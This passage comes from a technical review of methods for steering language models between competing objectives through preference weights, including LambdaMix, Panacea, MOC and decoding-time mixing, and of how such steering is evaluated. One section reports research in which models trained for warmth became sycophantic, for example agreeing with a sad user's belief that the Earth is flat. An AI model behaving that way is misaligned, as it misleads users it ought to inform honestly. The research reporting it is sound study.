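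Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front with either rule under two assumptions: the policy can produce any probability distribution over answers, and the adapter can reach the best combined score for every vector. They consider both easy to satisfy. The second looks demanding, since the vector changes only one strength per attribute in each matrix. They did find that an adapter with as few as four such terms performed about as well as fine-tuning all of a 7-billion-parameter model, but that test covered only one fixed behaviour rather than a range.

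He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, go back to writing the vector in the prompt but change what the training rewards. Their method, MOC (multi-objective control), maximises the weighted total as usual and also subtracts a penalty when the scores stray too far from the vector itself:

penalty = max(0, mean squared difference between scores and weights − 0.1)

To make scores and weights comparable, the researchers rescale each score so that its running average becomes 1 and a score one standard deviation lower becomes 0.5. At each update, a formula balances the two terms so that the step improves both where possible. He and colleagues simplified this calculation enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

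The penalty turns weights into something like target scores. A user with weights (0.5, 0.5) gets a target of 0.5 on both attributes, one standard deviation below average, so an excellent answer can incur the penalty for overshooting. Only the weighted total favors higher scores. Even so, the penalty seems to help. When He and colleagues removed it, the rank correlation between the requested weights and the model's scores fell from 0.96 to 0.56, and the range of good trade-offs shrank.

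High reward scores don't guarantee sensible answers. In one test, the model was asked how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten. With all the weight on helpfulness, it suggested moving slowly and distracting the animal with food. With equal weights on humour and helpfulness, it recommended enchantments and leather armour.

### LambdaMix: one adapter for each attribute

LambdaMix, the method of Karouzos and Aletras, combines the averaging of rewarded soups with joint training. It gives each attribute its own adapter and mixes the adapters according to the preference vector:

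W = W₀ + c(w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂)

W₀ is again a frozen matrix of the original model, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ are the two adapters' additions, and c is a constant. Every B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves like the original whatever the weights. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Take a preference vector, such as (0.8, 0.2), and mix the adapters in those proportions.
2. Have the mixed model write eight answers to a prompt.
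3. Score each answer on both attributes. For each attribute separately, subtract the average of the eight scores and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Multiply the results by the same weights, 0.8 and 0.2, add them up, and standardise the totals across the whole batch.
5. Update both adapters to make the answers with above-average totals more likely.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, is based on judging each answer against others from the same model. A further penalty limits how far the model drifts from the original. Training starts with equal weights and gradually includes more extreme ones.

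Normalising the rewards separately can move an answer's total from above average to below it. Suppose eight answers have a standard deviation of 2 points in helpfulness and 0.5 in harmlessness, and one answer is 2 points more helpful than average and 1 point less harmless. With weights of 0.5 each, its raw total is half a point above average. After normalisation, it is one standard deviation above average in helpfulness but two below in harmlessness, so its total is below average. Normalisation stops an attribute from dominating just because its scores are more spread out. But a point of harmlessness now counts four times as much as a point of helpfulness, and the ratio will be different on the next prompt. The weight vector therefore no longer sets a fixed trade-off between the raw scores, as Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge.

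They compared methods mainly by hypervolume, the area of score combinations that at least one of a method's settings matches or beats. In the earlier table, answer B alone covers 60 × 60 = 3,600 square points, measured from zero on both scores. Answers C and A add 152 and 120, for a total of 3,872. A larger hypervolume means better trade-offs, but one good compromise, such as B, can account for nearly all of it.

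The main test used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for training models to be helpful without causing harm. Karouzos and Aletras trained four models and tested each steerable method with eleven weight vectors on 1,354 new prompts. They rescaled the scores so that −9 became 0 and 9 became 1. The table gives the hypervolumes.

| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
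| Original model | 0.3669 | 0.6204 | 0.6850 | 0.6972 |
| Panacea | 0.3733 | 0.6328 | 0.6906 | 0.7070 |
| MOC | 0.3531 | 0.5272 | 0.7102 | 0.7066 |
| Two merged adapters, as in rewarded soups | 0.6239 | 0.7373 | 0.7426 | 0.7479 |
| Conditional Language Policy, prompt version | 0.4402 | 0.7466 | 0.7760 | 0.7962 |
| HoE | 0.7844 | 0.7580 | 0.7602 | 0.7657 |
| LambdaMix | 0.7625 | 0.7913 | 0.8735 | 0.8547 |

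LambdaMix beat every other method on the three Qwen models. On Qwen3.5-9B it scored 0.8735, compared with 0.7760 for the next best method. On Olmo 3 7B, however, HoE (hierarchical mixture of experts) came first. HoE trains an adapter for each attribute, then a router that chooses among those adapters and a merged one. It samples three times as many answers in training as LambdaMix. The extra samples may have mattered more for Olmo, which started much further behind, but the experiment doesn't test this.

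The low scores for Panacea and MOC may reflect the set-up more than the methods. Karouzos and Aletras rebuilt both for GRPO-style training. In their version of Panacea, the scale s starts at zero. With the default learning rate of one millionth and 500 updates, it could probably grow to only a few ten-thousandths, leaving the user's weights with little influence. The comparison with merged adapters is more informative, because those are ordinary adapters trained with the same kind of normalised reward.

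LambdaMix also did well on school mathematics problems with formatting instructions, where the attributes were correctness and compliance with the instructions. On Qwen3.5-9B its hypervolume was 0.8099, against 0.6947 for the best rival, but HoE again did best on Olmo. Karouzos and Aletras also had two of the models rewrite online comments to reveal less about their writers. LambdaMix did best on both models without the separate normalisation, but only on the larger one with it. Normalisation raised hypervolume on all four models for helpfulness and harmlessness, on two of four for mathematics, and on neither of the two tested on rewriting, so a developer would have to try both versions.

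### Why the vector has to do both jobs

LambdaMix uses the preference vector both to mix the adapters and to weight the rewards. To find out whether both uses matter, Karouzos and Aletras trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B in which one or both stayed fixed at equal weights, then tested every version at the same eleven mixtures. Each range in the table is the highest average score minus the lowest.

| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
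|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights | 0.8735 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

If training varies only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights, a user could move the weights from one extreme to the other and see almost no change in the model's output. When only the mixture varies, training pushes every mixture towards the same balance of rewards, so nothing makes the adapters differ. When only the reward weights vary, the adapters always contribute equally, so nothing ties one to helpfulness and the other to harmlessness.

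A model can reach a high hypervolume while barely responding to the weights. The one in the bottom row scored 0.8203, higher than any rival method on Qwen3.5-9B. Nearly half of LambdaMix's lead over the prompt version of Conditional Language Policy therefore doesn't depend on steering, and may come from training two adapters instead of one.

### Combining predictions as the answer is written

The merged models of rewarded soups only approximate what happens when several models run together. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, run them together. Their method, multi-objective decoding, also starts with one specialist model per attribute. At each step, every specialist gives a probability to each possible next token, and the program picks the token with the highest weighted product:

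score = π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ × … × πₙ^wₙ

Suppose a user makes a risky request. The helpful specialist gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the harmless specialist gives them 0.05 and 0.7. With equal weights, "Sure" scores 0.17 and "Sorry" 0.26, so the answer begins with "Sorry". Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.8 changes the scores to 0.37 and 0.15, so the answer begins with "Sure" instead.

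There is a good reason to multiply. Reinforcement learning for language models normally includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. With the usual form of penalty, the best possible policy for a reward Rᵢ gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(Rᵢ/β). Raising each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

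π₀ × e^((w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ)/β)

because the weights add up to 1. This is the best possible policy for the weighted total, so perfect specialists would make further training unnecessary. Real specialists are imperfect, however, and the result holds for whole answers, while the program chooses one token at a time. Shi and colleagues also show that merging has no such guarantee. With the usual penalty, the best policy for a given vector may not correspond to any average of the specialists' parameters.

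In Shi and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8% more reward than rewarded soups when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally. It balanced harmlessness against humour less well than multi-objective RLHF, but RLHF required training a separate model for each set of weights. The specialist models only need to share a tokenizer, so they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter one, which merging can't do. The weights can also be negative, as long as they sum to 1.

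The drawback is that every specialist has to run for every token. GenARM (Xu and colleagues, 2025) and PARM (Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead keep one frozen language model and guide it with autoregressive reward models. These score an answer token by token as it is generated, so they can help choose the next token, whereas ordinary reward models score only finished answers. As Karouzos and Aletras describe them, GenARM has a separate reward model for each attribute, while PARM has a single one that takes the preference vector as an input.

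### What a new vector costs

The table compares the methods for n attributes.

| Method | Training runs | Parameters stored | Cost of a new vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | One per vector | One model or adapter per vector | Another training run |
| Rewarded soups, personalized soups | n | n models or adapters | Averaging the parameters |
| Conditional Language Policy, parameter version | 1 | Shared parameters and several sets to combine | Combining the sets |
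| Panacea | 1 | One adapter with n extra terms | Changing n numbers per matrix |
| MOC | 1 | One adapter | A different prompt |
| LambdaMix | 1 | n adapters | Mixing the adapters |
| Multi-objective decoding | n | n models or adapters | No preparation, but n predictions per token |
| GenARM | n reward models | Main model and n reward models | No preparation, but n + 1 predictions per token |
| PARM | 1 reward model | Main model and one reward model | No preparation, but two predictions per token |

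For two attributes on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix needed one training run and 32,000 sampled answers. Five specialists trained at different weights needed five runs and 160,000 answers, and a user could choose only from those five. LambdaMix's adapters have 13.2 million parameters, about 0.15% of the model's size, compared with 33.1 million for the specialists. Merging two adapters needed the same storage as LambdaMix but required two runs and 64,000 answers. Putting the weights in the prompt needed one run, 32,000 answers and 6.6 million parameters. Karouzos and Aletras didn't compare running time.

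Mixed adapters make it harder to serve many people at once because each weight vector produces a different model, whereas putting the weights in the prompt lets everyone use the same parameters. A company could save a merged copy for each common vector, or keep the adapters separate and weight their outputs for each user, which takes a little more computation per token. Either option takes much less computation than running several full models.

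### More than two attributes

Most of the evidence concerns two attributes. With weights set in steps of 0.1, the number of possible weight vectors grows from 11 for two attributes to 92,378 for ten. Merging ten specialists equally also applies each one's changes at a tenth of their full strength, so the merged model may stay close to the original unless the specialists learned similar things.

Rame and colleagues averaged four models trained for a chat assistant and found a good balance between the four rewards. But all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, so they probably conflicted less than helpfulness and brevity do. The personalized soups blended three preferences at a time, and Shi and colleagues also used up to three attributes.

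He and colleagues measured how adding a third attribute affects control. With two attributes, the order of MOC's scores matched the order of the weights perfectly, a rank correlation of 1. With harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together, the correlation averaged 0.66 across the attributes and was lowest for helpfulness, at 0.51. The two figures come from slightly different calculations, but the drop is large. Rewards-in-Context did worse, averaging 0.33. He and colleagues also report good results with six objectives, but in a simple game about collecting fruit from a tree that involves no language.

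Panacea has the most ambitious tests on language models, with up to ten attributes. Zhong and colleagues report that it beat the alternatives throughout and showed no sign of reaching a limit at ten. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) also tests up to ten, using values, rights and duties scored by Kaleido. Its program sets the weights itself and changes them as it generates the answer, to protect whichever attribute is doing worst. This always beat equal weights and added less than 4.5% to the time per token, but with every method tested, the score on the worst-served attribute fell as the researchers added more attributes. Karouzos and Aletras have so far tested LambdaMix with only two attributes.

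## Whether changing a weight changes the answers as asked

A user who raises the weight on brevity expects shorter answers, and expects to lose no more helpfulness than necessary. Sorensen and colleagues give a formal version of this expectation. Let f be a trade-off, such as 0.8 × helpfulness + 0.2 × brevity, and let M(f) be the model steered to it. The model is steerable to a set of trade-offs if, for every pair f and g in the set,

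f(M(f)) ≥ f(M(g))

A user whose trade-off is f should never get a higher total under f's weights by entering g's weights instead.

LambdaMix, which mixes one adapter per attribute according to the weights, nearly passes the test. The table shows its average scores on Qwen3.5-9B at two neighbouring settings, and each setting's total under both sets of weights. The weight on helpfulness is listed first.

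| Setting | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at (0.4, 0.6) | Total at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 5.501 | 8.622 | 7.37 | 7.06 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5.586 | 8.487 | 7.33 | 7.04 |

A user with weights (0.4, 0.6) does best by entering them. A user with equal weights would also do slightly better by entering (0.4, 0.6), so strictly speaking the model fails for that user. But the difference is only about 0.02 points, which is too small to notice and could easily be chance.

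A larger weakness of the test is that it allows ties, so a model that completely ignores the weights passes. For a benchmark, Sorensen and colleagues suggest adding up f(M(f)) over all the trade-offs, which also rewards high scores. Karouzos and Aletras, who developed LambdaMix, report an average of this kind on a scale from 0 to 1. LambdaMix gets 0.910 on Qwen3.5-9B, but Panacea gets 0.830 even though its scores hardly change with the weights. Other measures are therefore needed to tell whether changing the weights has any effect.

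### How far the scores move, and in which direction

Karouzos and Aletras use two such measures. An attribute's span is its highest average score across the tested settings minus its lowest. A reversal is a step that raises an attribute's weight but lowers its average score. With eleven tested settings, each attribute has ten steps. If changing the weight had no effect and the scores varied at random, about five of the ten steps would be reversals.

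The table shows the results on Qwen3.5-9B. Its last column counts the settings on the method's own Pareto front.

| Method | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Reversals (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Settings on the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.931 | 1.982 | 1, 0 | 10 of 11 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.300 | 0.379 | 3, 2 | 5 of 11 |
| HoE | 0.823 | 0.740 | 5, 3 | 2 of 11 |
| Two merged adapters | 0.510 | 0.726 | 3, 1 | 6 of 11 |
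| MOC | 0.190 | 0.152 | 6, 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Panacea | 0.156 | 0.121 | 5, 5 | 3 of 11 |

Only LambdaMix clearly does what a user would expect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.931 between two answers means a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one about 87% of the time. A gap of 0.300 means about 57%, so most users of the prompt version would struggle to notice the difference between its extremes. Panacea and MOC have about as many reversals as chance would produce, though rebuilding them for this comparison may have hurt their results. A wide span isn't enough, because only two of HoE's settings are worth choosing even though its scores move further than the prompt version's.

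Hypervolume can be high even when changing a weight doesn't change the answers as asked, as the version of LambdaMix trained only at equal weights showed. Even in the full version, the equal-weights setting alone covers 0.787, or 90% of the 0.8735 that all eleven settings cover. No rival method covers as much as 0.787 on this model, even with all its settings, so LambdaMix would still rank first with its control fixed at 0.5.

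LambdaMix responds better to weight changes on some models than on others. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, harmlessness has a span of only 0.319, and three of its ten steps are reversals. On Olmo 3 7B, the spans are 3.743 and 4.939, with no reversals.

Its clearest success is on school math problems with instructions about the form of the answer. As the weight on accuracy rises from 0 to 1 on Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy rises from 0.470 to 0.953 and compliance with the instructions falls from 0.978 to 0.745. Neither score reverses direction at any step. When the weights are given in the prompt instead, accuracy moves by only 0.073, and nine of the twenty steps are reversals.

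An answer counts as accurate only if the right number appears between special answer tags, but some instructions ask for the whole reply in another format or in at most 40 words. A reply that follows such an instruction but omits the tags counts as wrong even if its number is right. Part of the trade-off is therefore between two incompatible formats, so these figures don't mean that the model forgets how to do arithmetic when accuracy has no weight.

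Small test sets can also make spans look more precise than they are. Karouzos and Aletras had models rewrite 111 online comments, then asked another model whether each rewrite still revealed a personal attribute, such as the writer's age. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's span on this measure was 0.072, or eight comments. The prompt version's span was 0.009, or one comment.

### A good average and a bad answer

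Spans and reversals describe averages, but a user reads one answer at a time. Karouzos and Aletras give an example prompt that asks for popular manipulation techniques in marketing. The table shows how LambdaMix answered it at three settings on Qwen3.5-9B.

| Weight on harmlessness | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines, and offers ethical marketing strategies instead | 4.7 | 10.6 | 7.65 |
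| 0.5 | Explains scarcity tactics and warns against fake countdown timers | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.75 |
| 0 | Explains price anchoring and says that ethical marketing is transparent | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.90 |

As the weight on harmlessness falls, the harmlessness score drops from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rises to 7.8. A user who weights both attributes equally gets the worst of the three answers by those weights, and would get a higher score on both attributes by giving harmlessness no weight. Averaged over 1,354 prompts, however, this model's harmlessness score never rose as its weight fell.

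The scores may be partly at fault. Two of the answers each describe a sales tactic and add a caveat, and it isn't obvious why one should be scored two points more harmful than the other. But whether the fault is in the model or the scorer, a user can't count on a small change in the weights to improve a particular answer.

*Beyond Compromise* (2026) plots the whole distribution of rewards as the weights on two attributes go from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), and reports a clear shift in the requested direction. Unlike SteerLM's toxicity averages, the distribution can show whether most answers changed a little or a few changed a lot. But it doesn't track individual prompts, so many answers could move in the opposite direction even as the distribution shifts as requested. The simplest remedy would be to answer each prompt at two settings and report how often raising an attribute's weight raised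 its reward.

### Compromises that no weights select

Even a model that followed its weights perfectly would never select some compromises, such as answer C in the earlier table. For a more extreme case, suppose there are three ways to write to the friend with the bad business plan. A blunt letter scores 90 for candour and 10 for kindness, a flattering one scores 10 and 90, and a tactful one scores 45 and 45. With a weight of w on candour, the totals are:

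- blunt: 90w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 80w
- flattering: 10w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 80w
- tactful: 45

The totals for the blunt and flattering letters always add up to 100, so one of them is at least 50 and the tactful letter never wins. Moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the choice from flattery to bluntness, but moves that stay below 0.49 or above 0.51 change nothing. A model that behaved like this would pass Sorensen and colleagues' formal test, because every user would get the highest total available under their weights. But the control would be useless to a user who wanted tact.

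Roijers and colleagues conclude that policies found with linear weights, and random mixtures of them, are enough whenever randomising is allowed. This is fair if the user cares only about averages over many answers, but someone who needs a single letter gets it from just one of the mixed policies, so it may not have the balance of attributes that the mixture has on average.

The Tchebycheff rule, which judges each option only by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score, does select the tactful letter. With an ideal of 90 on both attributes, it selects that letter for any weight on candour between 0.36 and 0.64. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) compared three such rules for reinforcement learning and identified this one as the most suitable.

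However, the formula is harder to train with. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that it has a kink wherever a different attribute becomes the worst, which slows training. Each halving of the error takes about four times as many steps. A smoothed version removes the kink. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight-conditioned policies on resource allocation problems, found that this version gave the most reliable hypervolume where the front had deep inward curves. The formula also requires the ideal scores, which are rarely known in advance, so the benchmark estimates them during training.

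### What a weight of 0.5 means

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the score it multiplies. Suppose answer X gets 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 5 out of 10 for harmlessness, while answer Y gets 6 for both. With equal weights, X wins by 6.5 to 6. If a developer reports harmlessness out of 100 instead, X's scores become 8 and 50, Y's become 6 and 60, and Y wins by 33 to 29 even though the user's weights are the same. Multiplying one attribute's scores by c turns a weight of 0.5 into an effective weight of c/(c + 1), which is 0.91 when c is 10. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the effective weight.

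Attributes whose scores vary more also count for more, as with helpfulness and verbosity in HelpSteer2. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn musical scores into programs, describes how this happens in group-relative training. If the training code adds up the weighted rewards before standardising the total, a reward that varies a lot can dominate, whatever weights the developer intended.

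LambdaMix avoids this by standardising each reward separately before weighting it, a technique from *GDPO* (2026). This also preserves distinctions that would be lost if the rewards were added first. Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt, and each answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format. The better answer earns one point on the first prompt and both points on the second, while the other answer earns none on either. If training adds the points and then standardises within each prompt, both better answers get the same credit. Standardising each reward separately gives twice as much credit to the answer that earned both points.

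But it also makes the rate at which raw scores trade off against each other vary from prompt to prompt. The two LambdaMix settings at the start of this section give a rough idea of the effect. Moving from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) raised helpfulness by 0.085 points and lowered harmlessness by 0.135, a loss of about 1.6 points for each point gained. With equal weights, the model should lose at most one point of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness it gains. It behaved as if the user had given helpfulness a weight of about 0.61, although differences this small may be partly chance.

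Standardising can also affect the control. When Karouzos and Aletras used it with Qwen3.6-27B to rewrite comments, it removed three reversals, but five of the eleven settings gave identical scores, whereas all eleven scores differed without it.

A developer could avoid much of this problem by telling users what each setting does instead of what its number means. On the mathematics task, for instance, moving the control from one end to the other raises accuracy by 48 points and lowers compliance by 23. That is easier to judge than a choice between 0.4 and 0.6, although the developer would have to measure these effects again for each model and kind of task.

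### Attributes that nobody asked to change

The measures so far cover only the attributes the user is weighting. A request for harder vocabulary might also make a text more formal, which neither spans nor reversals would reveal. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured such side effects by asking models to rewrite texts. Its requests were in words, such as "make this slightly more formal", so it tested written instructions, not numerical weights.

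The study scored four attributes from 0 to 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each score came from a fixed formula, such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade for reading difficulty, so errors by an AI judge couldn't distort the results. The main test used 64 source texts from news, novels, social media and screen synopses, with 32 goals for each. Each goal was to change three attributes and leave the fourth alone.

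The researchers divide a model's error into two parts:

- miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ size of the requested change
- side effects = movement at right angles to the request ÷ size of the actual change

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants difficulty at 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3. The straight-line distance between the old and new scores is 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3 ÷ 0.42 = 0.71.

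This example is typical of Chang and colleagues' results. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had the lowest median side-effect score of the models in the main comparison, at 0.718, so its rewrites typically moved about 46° away from the requested direction. Larger models made changes closer to the requested size. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455 but hardly reduced side effects.

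Reading difficulty and formality were the most closely entangled. When asked only for a harder text, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. Its average error was 0.404 on requests to move the two attributes together and 0.535 on requests to move them in opposite directions. Harder texts are often more formal, but the formulas measure different things, so a writer could change either one alone. Correlated reward scores cause a similar problem for weights, and here the correlation seems to lie in how the model writes as well as in the data.

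Telling the model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Having the model write several answers and keeping the best one helped, but each doubling of the number of answers reduced the median error by at most 0.031. Chang and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by reinforcement learning on difficulty and formality alone. The table gives the average results.

| Model | Total error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
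|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 answers | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on total error made the model much better at making the requested change but did not reduce side effects. The side-effect comparison unfairly favors the untrained model because it copied the source text for 13.2% of requests, and a copy has no side effects. The untrained model's miscalibration of 0.986 is about what a model would get by never changing anything.

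Chang and colleagues also report that training almost closed the gap in side effects between requests to move the attributes together and requests to move them apart. But most of this change came from side effects rising on the easier requests, from 0.216 to 0.322. On the harder requests, they fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists, though newer models would probably do better. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control gets steadily worse as the requested behaviour becomes more specific, even with one request at a time. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) measured how far one trait could move while a second, correlated trait was pushed to either extreme. Under an iterative method, it could move about 1.5 to 1.8 points. A method with an explicit numerical parameter for each trait raised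 this to between 3.0 and 3.2, and separating the traits' directions added as much as 0.47 more. The traits still affected each other, but much less than under the iterative method.

### Warmer answers and wrong answers

Users can easily see a change in formality but may miss a drop in accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier style makes models less reliable. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

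The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

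Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about the same on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. This suggests that warmth caused the damage, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

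Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. On the trivia, misconception and medical tests, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. They attribute these drops to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions. When they instead trained on 4,803 examples resembling the test tasks, even uniformly warm replies hardly reduced accuracy on those three tests.

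Both results may hold for the models tested. Small models lose abilities more easily in any extra training, and the cold-style control covered only larger ones. Shi and colleagues' own results also give some reason to suspect warmth. One of their tests checks whether pressure makes a model contradict the answers it gives without pressure. Training on the task-like examples with warm replies lowered honesty on this test in all three models, and Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27. Llama's score fell only to 0.42 when the tone was suited to each task, but that training also included firm replies to users who were wrong, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of warmth either.

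Their experiment with prompts is closer to a user turning up a control. They gave GPT-4o-mini four instructions of increasing warmth, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell at each step, from 91.5% to 84.6%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts kept accuracy within about one point of the starting level. On the small Llama model, a general instruction to be warm raised accuracy in mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved it in medical reasoning. A side effect found in one model may therefore be absent or reversed in another.

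None of these studies trained a model to follow numerical weights, and the models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026. But a developer who offers a weight on warmth could check for the same problem. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) provides a suitable procedure for steering methods in general. It compares the steered model with the original on the same prompts at several steering strengths, and covers language quality, knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and safety. Running those tests at every weight setting would show which settings make the model less accurate, including on attributes that users can't weight.

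## How a person's weights are found

All the methods so far take the preference vector as given. Users must state their weights, or a program must estimate them from users' choices, writing or past behavior. The table compares five approaches.

| Approach | What the person does | What the system computes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers or sliders | Enters a number for each attribute | Divides each number by the total | The numbers may not match the trade-offs the person would make |
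| Presets | Picks a name, such as "concise" | Looks up settings that the developer chose | No preset may fit, and the name hides the trade-off |
| Comparisons | Chooses the better of two answers, several times | Fits weights that make those choices likely | A few choices leave a wide range of weights possible |
| Self-description | Writes about values and tastes | Usually nothing, as the text goes straight into the prompt | The model may act on the wrong part of the description |
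| Past conversations | Nothing extra | Estimates weights from ratings or behaviour | People's behaviour depends on much besides the attributes |

### Stating weights and picking presets

Suppose a user gives helpfulness a 6 and brevity a 2. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the system will give up three points of brevity for one point of helpfulness. The user may have meant only that helpfulness matters more. *LoRe* (2025) says that people find it hard to state precisely the weights they want. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) says that people often can't fully explain why they prefer one answer to another. Each paper assumes its claim without testing it.

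People seem to stand by broad statements of what they want. For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, showed 530 of them their statements, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Nearly half made changes, mostly small ones. But it is easy to agree with your own old statement, and these statements contained no numbers. A proper test of stated weights would ask people to set them, predict how the answers will change, and set them again some weeks later without seeing the first set.

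With presets, users don't have to choose numbers, but the developer decides how much length or candour to trade for friendliness. Presets can also work without attribute weights. Kirk and colleagues write that consumer services, such as those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, typically personalise a model by adding information about the user to its system prompt. A tone menu can similarly add an instruction such as "be warm and brief", and a slider can add "be slightly warmer". So users can't tell from a slider whether the model responds to attribute weights.

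### Working backwards from choices

A program can instead work out the weights from a user's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method is the same Bradley–Terry formula that trains reward models, except that d, the difference between the two answers' scores, now depends on the user's weights:

d = w₁Δ₁ + … + wₙΔₙ

Each Δ is the first answer's score on an attribute minus the second's. The larger the weighted difference, the more likely the choice.

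Suppose a user compares three pairs of answers, with each answer scored out of 10 for helpfulness and brevity. In the first pair, the user chooses the answer that is 2 points more helpful but 2 points less brief. In the second, the user chooses the answer that is 3 points briefer but 1 point less helpful. In the third, the user chooses the answer that is 3 points more helpful but 1 point less brief. The table shows how probable each choice would be under four possible weights on helpfulness, with the rest of the weight on brevity.

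| Weight on helpfulness | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 55% | 86% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 35% | 93% | 27% |

A weight of 0.7 fits best, but 0.5 and 0.9 fit almost as well, so three choices rule out very little. If the user saw ten pairs of each kind and always chose the same way, 0.7 would still fit best, but 0.5 would be only about a seventh as likely as 0.7.

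This calculation is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that a computer can run almost instantly. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a system called PReF, which doesn't require the weights to add up to 1. Larger weights make the predicted choices more decisive, so the size of the weights measures how consistently the user chooses. A penalty on large weights keeps a few choices from producing extreme weights.

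PReF also saves questions by choosing which pair to show next. It looks for the pair whose outcome it can predict least well, given what it has already learned about the user:

uncertainty = √(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ), where H = βI + Σ pₛ(1 − pₛ) Δₛ Δₛᵀ

Here Δ is the list of score differences for a possible next pair, and the sum runs over the pairs the user has already judged. An earlier pair contributes most to the sum when its predicted probability, pₛ, was near 50%. The constant β comes from the penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. If the earlier pairs differed in length but barely in humour, H is large for length and small for humour, so the program next shows a pair that differs in humour. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

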